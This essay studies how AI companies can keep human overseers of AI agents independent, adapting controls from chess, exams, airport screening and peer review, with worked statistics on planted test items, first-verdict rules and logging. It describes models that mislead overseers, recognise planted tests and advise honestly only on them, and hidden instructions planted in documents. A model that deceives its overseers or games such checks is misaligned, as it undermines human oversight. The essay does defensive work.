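Even outside evaluators can't easily separate the AI they use from the AI they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no pay for these assessments, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The evaluators may therefore be working with a model from the company they are evaluating. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and they would be less capable without the model. The same overlap occurs inside the companies. The Rundown AI reports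 Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

A chess player's helper wants him to win, so statistical tests for cheating in chess look for play that is too good. Harmful coaching would instead make an overseer's decisions worse, but so do fatigue, haste and a lack of expertise, which are much more common.

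#### A rating and a right answer

A chess federation knows roughly how often a player rated 2100 will find the engine's move. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a particular engineer should reject an agent's work, because the right rate depends on how much of the work is faulty.

In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 pieces of work have a serious fault, and an overseer working alone catches 8 of them. If he approves 100 in a row, something is probably wrong, because the chance of this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,200. But if the company has switched to a better model and only one piece in 100 is faulty, he would reject an average of 0.8 in 100, and the chance of 100 approvals in a row would be 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. The company hired him to find out the fault rate, and unless it already knows that rate, it can't tell whether the model has improved or he has stopped judging for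 himself.

Chess officials can also compare every move with the choice of an engine stronger than any human. For a hard piece of research, the strongest available judge may be the model that produced it, and mistakes may surface only after publication. The day after releasing its model's mathematical manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An expert can eventually check a proof, but there may be no such check for many of METR's questions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

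#### An end to the game

Contests are much shorter than the job of overseeing AI. A chess player gives up his phone for an afternoon, and the most recent conclave ended on its second day. An engineer who approves 50 actions a day makes about 11,500 decisions in a working year. If a model's misleading advice leads to a seriously harmful approval once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such approval in a year is about 68%.

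One advantage of the large number of decisions is that even a small bias could show up quickly, if there were a reliable standard to measure it against. A chess player who takes one hint per game needs about 175 games before his expected z-score reaches 2.5, and few players play that many serious games in a year, whereas an engineer makes 175 decisions in less than four days. The standard would need regular updating, because companies replace their models every few months, and the new model may make different mistakes and explain them more persuasively.

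## Which controls carry over to AI oversight

An AI company could borrow controls from chess, exams, courts or conferences to keep its overseers' judgements independent. Each control depends on an assumption about the helper, the room or the task. Many of these assumptions fail when the helper may also be the system under review.

### Keeping advice away from the overseer

Searches of chess players may have deterred some people from bringing a phone, but they rarely found one, because it was usually hidden elsewhere in the building. A search can only catch advice that comes through a forbidden device. An engineer who reviews an agent's code needs a computer, and if the agent's summary misleads him, the advice is in the document he has to read. Searching everyone who approves code would cause a lot of trouble for little protection.

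A device-free room makes more sense for a small number of reviews. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of work by the company's internal agents each week, and people read about 50 of them. People could read those 50 in a room without models, but other models filter and summarise the transcripts first, so the readers would need the originals as well. With that change, searches carry over to a few important reviews.

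The Vatican can isolate its cardinals because elections are rare and the cardinals arrive well informed. Some decisions about AI are also rare and important, such as whether to release a model, start a very expensive training run or reduce the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want companies to list the decisions that only people should be allowed to make. If eight people spent a day on each of 12 such decisions a year, without access to models but free to question human colleagues, that would take 96 person-days, compared with a little over 400 for the last conclave.

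What these eight people read is a harder problem. If models wrote the briefing papers, they get the models' advice by reading them. Isolation carries over provided the company has someone check part of the briefing against the raw results beforehand, without a model's help.

A broadcast delay works when advice arrives too late to be useful. It doesn't work for an overseer, because the model that did the work encountered the problem before he did, and his approval can usually wait until he has read the advice. Making him wait also slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If an agent is already doing something harmful, waiting gives it more time to continue. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but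 the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company can achieve the same purpose without a delay by having the overseer decide before he sees any advice.

### Finding or restricting the help

Statistical triggers can expose heavy use of a chess engine, but they depend on ratings and right answers that a company usually lacks. The company can make a trigger useful by planting some cases whose right answers it knows.

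ICML's hidden watermark caught careless reviewers with little harm to honest ones. It works only if the reviewer submits text and the model obeys an instruction, hidden in the document, to include telltale phrases. Many overseers only click "approve" or "reject", so they produce no text in which the phrases could appear. Developers also want models to ignore hidden instructions, because attackers use them. The watermark carries over to written assessments, such as those by paid raters, if the employer has banned models, but it does nothing about unwitting coaching.

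Restricting the models that could coach an overseer is the control that carries over with the least change. Chinese companies restricted their chatbots during the national entrance exam, but candidates could still use a foreign service or a model on their own device. An AI company usually runs the models its overseers would consult, so it can decide which ones they may use during a review and record their answers, much as baseball's league could switch off a function on every team's tablet. It still can't control a model on an overseer's private phone.

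An independent party should keep the log, because a company that could edit it would be vouching for its own model. Holding the log would also let the company see what outside evaluators are about to test, if they plan their tests with its model.

Having two reviewers work apart helps only if they don't make the same mistakes for the same reason. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that veterinary radiologists agreed with one another more when an AI tool showed them its findings at the start. Someone who saw only the agreement could mistake it for two independent opinions. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite conflicting results in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* on whether adding a second person reduces the number of rare targets missed. Separate review carries over to AI oversight if the reviewers don't share a model or a summary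 and can't see each other's verdicts. It doubles the work, so most companies could use it only on a sample.

| Control | What it assumes | Does this hold for an overseer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and device-free rooms | Advice needs a forbidden device | Not if the advice is in the material | Carries over if changed: a few reviews, using original records |
| Isolation | Decisions are rare, and people arrive informed | For a few major decisions | Carries over if changed: people check the briefing first |
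| Delay | Late advice is useless | No | Does not carry over; replace it with judgement before advice |
| Statistical triggers | Someone knows the person's ability and the right answer | Rarely | Carries over if changed: add planted test items |
| Hidden watermarks | The person submits a model's text | Only for written assessments | Carries over to written work under a ban |
| Provider-side controls and logs | The organiser can control the helper | Mostly, inside an AI company | Carries over, with an independent keeper for the log |
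| Two reviewers working apart | Their mistakes are independent | Not if they use the same model | Carries over if changed: no shared model or summary |

### Judgement before advice

The most useful replacement for delay is to require the overseer to examine the work and record a verdict, and his confidence in it, before seeing a model's assessment. He may then change his mind, but the first verdict stays on file.

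This makes the model's influence measurable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's. The weight of advice shows how far they move towards it:

*weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*.

If an overseer first puts the chance of a serious fault at 40%, the model estimates 10% and he settles on 25%, the weight he gave the advice is 0.5, because he moved halfway to the model's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI advice. A normalised version of the weight averaged 0.51, and the advice influenced the pathologists more when they were under time pressure.

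#### Whether the order reduces over-reliance

Fogliato and colleagues tested the rule on 19 radiologists employed by a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, while eight had to record their own answers first.

| Result | AI's opinion shown at once | Own opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
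| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement between radiologists (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two rows on correct answers cover only findings on which radiologists normally agree, because the right answer is more certain there. Recording an opinion first lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the rule improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The groups were small and the differences could be partly chance, but there is a real trade-off, because an overseer who resists bad advice may also resist good advice.

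The radiologists who decided first changed only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises a similar pattern in other research. People who decide first follow wrong advice less often, but experts who decide first also neglect advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

Recording an answer first gives much less protection against a model that argues. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In some groups the adviser was a language model that always argued for the wrong answer.

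When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they became wary of the unhelpful model, which persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently helpful one. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so they evidently couldn't tell which kind they had. Most overseers are closer to the participants without feedback, because they seldom find out quickly whether an approval was right.

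The questions were so hard that an earlier group had scored 47%, no better than guessing between two options. An expert with good reasons for his first answer should be harder to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support for this. In a small study of 27 people, those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. But Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than simply stating the answer did. This may help explain why the radiologists, who saw only the AI's findings and confidence scores, kept so firmly to their own opinions.

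Seeing the evidence before the AI's answer doesn't seem to help people judge better later, either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 552 American adults who practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The evidence-first group did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

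#### What to do with a changed verdict

A company can make better use of the overseer's first verdict by treating a change from "reject" to "approve" as a reason for a second review. Suppose 10 of 100 pieces of work contain a serious fault and an overseer would reject nine of them on his own. If advice from a misleading model then leads him to reverse 48% of those rejections, the rate in the experiment without feedback, he approves 5.3 faulty pieces instead of one.

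Now suppose each changed verdict goes to a colleague who hasn't seen the advice and also misses one fault in ten. If the two make independent mistakes, only about 0.4 of the 4.3 get through, for a total of 1.4. The colleague must also review sound work that the overseer first rejected and the model rightly defended, so it takes longer to act on honest advice.

The rule can't stop someone from secretly consulting a model before he records his first verdict. It also fails if he first reads the agent's account of its work. He has to start with the code, the data or the original transcript, which takes time. A company couldn't do this for everything its agents produce, so it would have to check the most important decisions and a random sample of the rest.

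### Planted test items

A chess federation learns a player's strength from his results. A company can learn something similar about an overseer by mixing cases with known answers into his ordinary work, without telling him which they are.

#### How airports plant weapons

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for many years. The software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Some systems instead show a picture of an entire prepared bag. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids giving the officer any sign that a planted image is coming. After the officer responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the image was planted. Officers log in individually, and the system keeps their results for at least 12 months. The same officer should not normally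 see the same picture of a prepared bag twice within a year.

Managers check the scores every month and send officers below a secret target for more training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports that follow the European rules, officers with low scores must also pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

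#### What planting is known to achieve

People miss a target more often when it is rare, so planting more targets may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that didn't. Officers also found the work more engaging. American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is in the United States.

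Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter among similar ones. In the first experiment, a target appeared on 10% of 250 ordinary screens. Adding 50 planted screens, all with a target, raised the share of screens with a target to 25%, and students then found more of the targets on the ordinary screens.

Planting targets mostly helped people find similar targets. In the last experiment, people searched for a T or an O, and one of the two letters appeared on 80% of the planted screens. Detection of that letter on ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A company that plants only security holes in code may therefore make its overseers better at finding security holes but no better at noticing a misleading summary of an experiment.

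Planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport officers rate 600 planted images. About a third contained a visible error or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Officers at that airport detected 88% of planted images on average, but they may have caught some of them because the images looked artificial.

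Tests with real people had a similar weakness. GAO reports that American airports sent testers through security with forbidden objects but struggled to find testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise. When an outside contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, the officers did worse, so the earlier scores had probably been too high.

#### Planting faults in an AI's work

Companies already plant faults to test their automated monitors. Apollo Research has done this for systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors, and they propose one. They cite airport security and clinical laboratories. American regulators require the laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of patients. Apollo runs this kind of test, so it has some interest in the proposal.

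People review so few agent transcripts that testing the reviewers would be slow. If a company planted five test items a week among the 50 transcripts that people read, collecting 20 results for the whole team would take four weeks. Collecting 20 results for each person on a five-person team would take 20 weeks. Planting the items among all the agents' work wouldn't help, because fewer than one transcript in 10,000 reaches a human reviewer.

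When an airport screener misses a planted image of a gun, nobody is harmed because the gun exists only in the picture. But an engineer who approves a planted security hole in real software leaves the software vulnerable, so the company has to plant the hole in a copy or block the release until someone has removed it.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in the AI's advice instead of in the work. This directly tests whether a person notices when the advice is wrong. The paper suggests letting doctors suspend the drills when the risk is too high, and never running them during real operations in settings such as nuclear command.

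An item planted to test an AI overseer has to look real to any model that advises him, as well as to him. Airport tests don't have this extra requirement. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model that recognised a planted item could give honest advice on it and misleading advice on everything else.

#### A worked example

Suppose that honest reviewers wrongly approve 10% of planted bad items, while coached reviewers wrongly approve 50%. Each reviewer gets 20 items, and the company flags anyone who approves at least eight. If a reviewer's chance of a mistake is *p* for each item and the items are independent, the chance of a flag is

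*P(8 or more mistakes) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8 to 20*.

The table gives the result for honest and coached reviewers, and for two others who matter in practice.

| Reviewer | Chance of a mistake per item | Expected mistakes in 20 | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 2 | 0.04% |
| Honest but overworked | 25% | 5 | 10% |
| Coached on everything | 50% | 10 | 87% |
| Coached on 2% of decisions | 10.8% | 2.2 | 0.07% |

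The test is very good at telling honest reviewers from those coached on everything. In chess, a few hints per game barely change the score, even over many games, but here each planted item has a known answer and the coaching does a lot of damage. The test also works whether or not the reviewer knows a model is steering him.

It fails when the coaching is rare, as the last row shows. An engineer who makes 11,500 decisions a year and gets misleading advice on 2% of them is coached 230 times. If a tenth of that work has a serious fault, he will approve 11 or 12 of the faulty pieces, instead of the two or three he would have missed alone. But his chance of being flagged is almost the same as an honest reviewer's. If the coaching affects only important decisions and the company plants items only among routine ones, the chances are identical.

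The company could plant test items among the important decisions, but there may be too few of these decisions for the test to work well. Suppose an overseer makes 12 major decisions a year and the company adds four planted ones. A quarter of the overseer's cases are then fake, and each fake may take days to prepare. If the company flags anyone who gets at least three of the four wrong, it catches only 31% of coached overseers and wrongly flags 0.4% of honest ones. For decisions this rare, the company would do better to rely on isolation and a second reviewer.

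#### What a flag means

A flag in the main example has a likelihood ratio of 0.87 divided by 0.0004, or roughly 2,100. The odds that a flagged reviewer was coached also depend on the base rate of coaching. If one reviewer in 100 is coached, those odds are about 21 to one. At one in 1,000 they fall to about two to one, and at one in 10,000 they are about five to one against coaching.

Even these odds hold only if every honest reviewer makes mistakes 10% of the time. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers, of whom ten are coached, and a tenth of the others are overworked and make more mistakes. The company should expect to flag about nine coached reviewers, ten overworked ones and, less than half the time, one ordinary honest reviewer. If it accused everyone it flagged of having hidden help, more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

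The company should still identify overworked reviewers, because they approve a quarter of the bad items. It can treat a flag as a sign that someone's approvals are unreliable, and look for the reason afterwards. For example, it can give the reviewer 20 new items in a room without models. If the reviewer's mistakes fall from ten to two, the advice was probably to blame. If the reviewer still makes five, they may need training or a smaller workload. A quiet room may also make people rush less, so some of the reviewer's colleagues should take the same test for comparison.

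### Banning help or disclosing it

ICML banned models for some of its reviewers, while ICLR allowed them if reviewers disclosed the help. AI companies face the same choice for oversight work.

People who favour a ban want to know whose judgement they are relying on. *AI's Latest Casualty*, a forum post about the ICML affair, argues that models let reviewers outsource their judgement without being accountable, and that peer review breaks when nobody can trace the judgement. Disclosure partly answers this complaint, because a log shows what the model contributed, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

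There is reason to doubt that he would. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) re-examines earlier experiments in which simple forms of AI assistance seemed to help people check a model's answers. Some of the benefit probably came from people having knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

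The strongest practical argument for allowing disclosed help is that there is too much work for people to review alone. People at leading AI companies already read only a tiny fraction of what agents do, and a ban on help would shrink that fraction. Models also find faults that people miss. A ban is also hard to enforce, as ICML found. Hunter and colleagues worry that people may use unmonitored AI to get around drills, and a ban gives overseers a similar motive. If they used AI secretly, the model would influence their oversight and the company would have no record of it.

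Whether overseers should be allowed to use a model depends largely on whether they can still tell when it is wrong, which will differ between tasks. A company can measure this by planting faults in the work they review. If reviewers of routine code miss 10% of planted faults alone and 5% with a model, the company should allow the model. If reviewers of safety reports miss 10% alone and 50% with a model, it should ban models from that task. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model.

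A mixed rule would probably serve most companies best. In most cases, overseers could consult an approved, logged model after recording their own verdict, but they would review a random 5% of cases without one. For someone who makes 50 decisions a day, that is two or three cases, or about 25 minutes at ten minutes each. People are more likely to obey a ban that short than one that lasts all day. The unaided cases would also keep overseers in practice and show how well they judge alone. Major decisions would need a stricter rule, with no access to a model while people reach their verdict.

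### Treating overseers fairly

A complete log of an overseer's conversations with a model contains his half-formed ideas, mistakes, and perhaps remarks about colleagues. If he expects his manager to read it, he may stop asking questions that would expose his ignorance, or ask them on his own phone. The company could log only the approved tool and only during reviews, delete the records after a fixed period, and let investigators open them only for a stated reason. The overseer should be able to read his own log, because he may need it to defend himself.

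Planted items can damage morale too. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who think someone could trick them at any moment may become anxious or start rejecting good advice. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill. Companies already send employees fake scam emails for similar reasons.

American airport officers complained that parts of their annual certification exam caused needless anxiety. Their agency split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice attempts at the practical tasks, and pass rates rose, according to GAO. Pass rates may have risen because the officers were calmer or because the exam was easier. Either way, a company that wants to measure people's normal work shouldn't make every planted item feel like a threat to their jobs.

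Hunter and colleagues would begin with a warning and move to a training course only if the problem continued. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who breaks the policy on models may have all his papers rejected. That penalty may suit people who deliberately broke a promise, but not an overseer who didn't know a model was misleading him.

Before a company acts on a flag, the overseer should see the items he missed and have a chance to explain his decisions to someone outside his team. Sometimes an item will have been unrealistically hard. American airport officials reconsider a planted image for this reason if officers miss it too often. The overseer's first verdicts can also count in his favor. If he rejected most of the planted items at first and approved them only after reading advice from the company's own model, the company should fix or withdraw the model before sending him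 for training.
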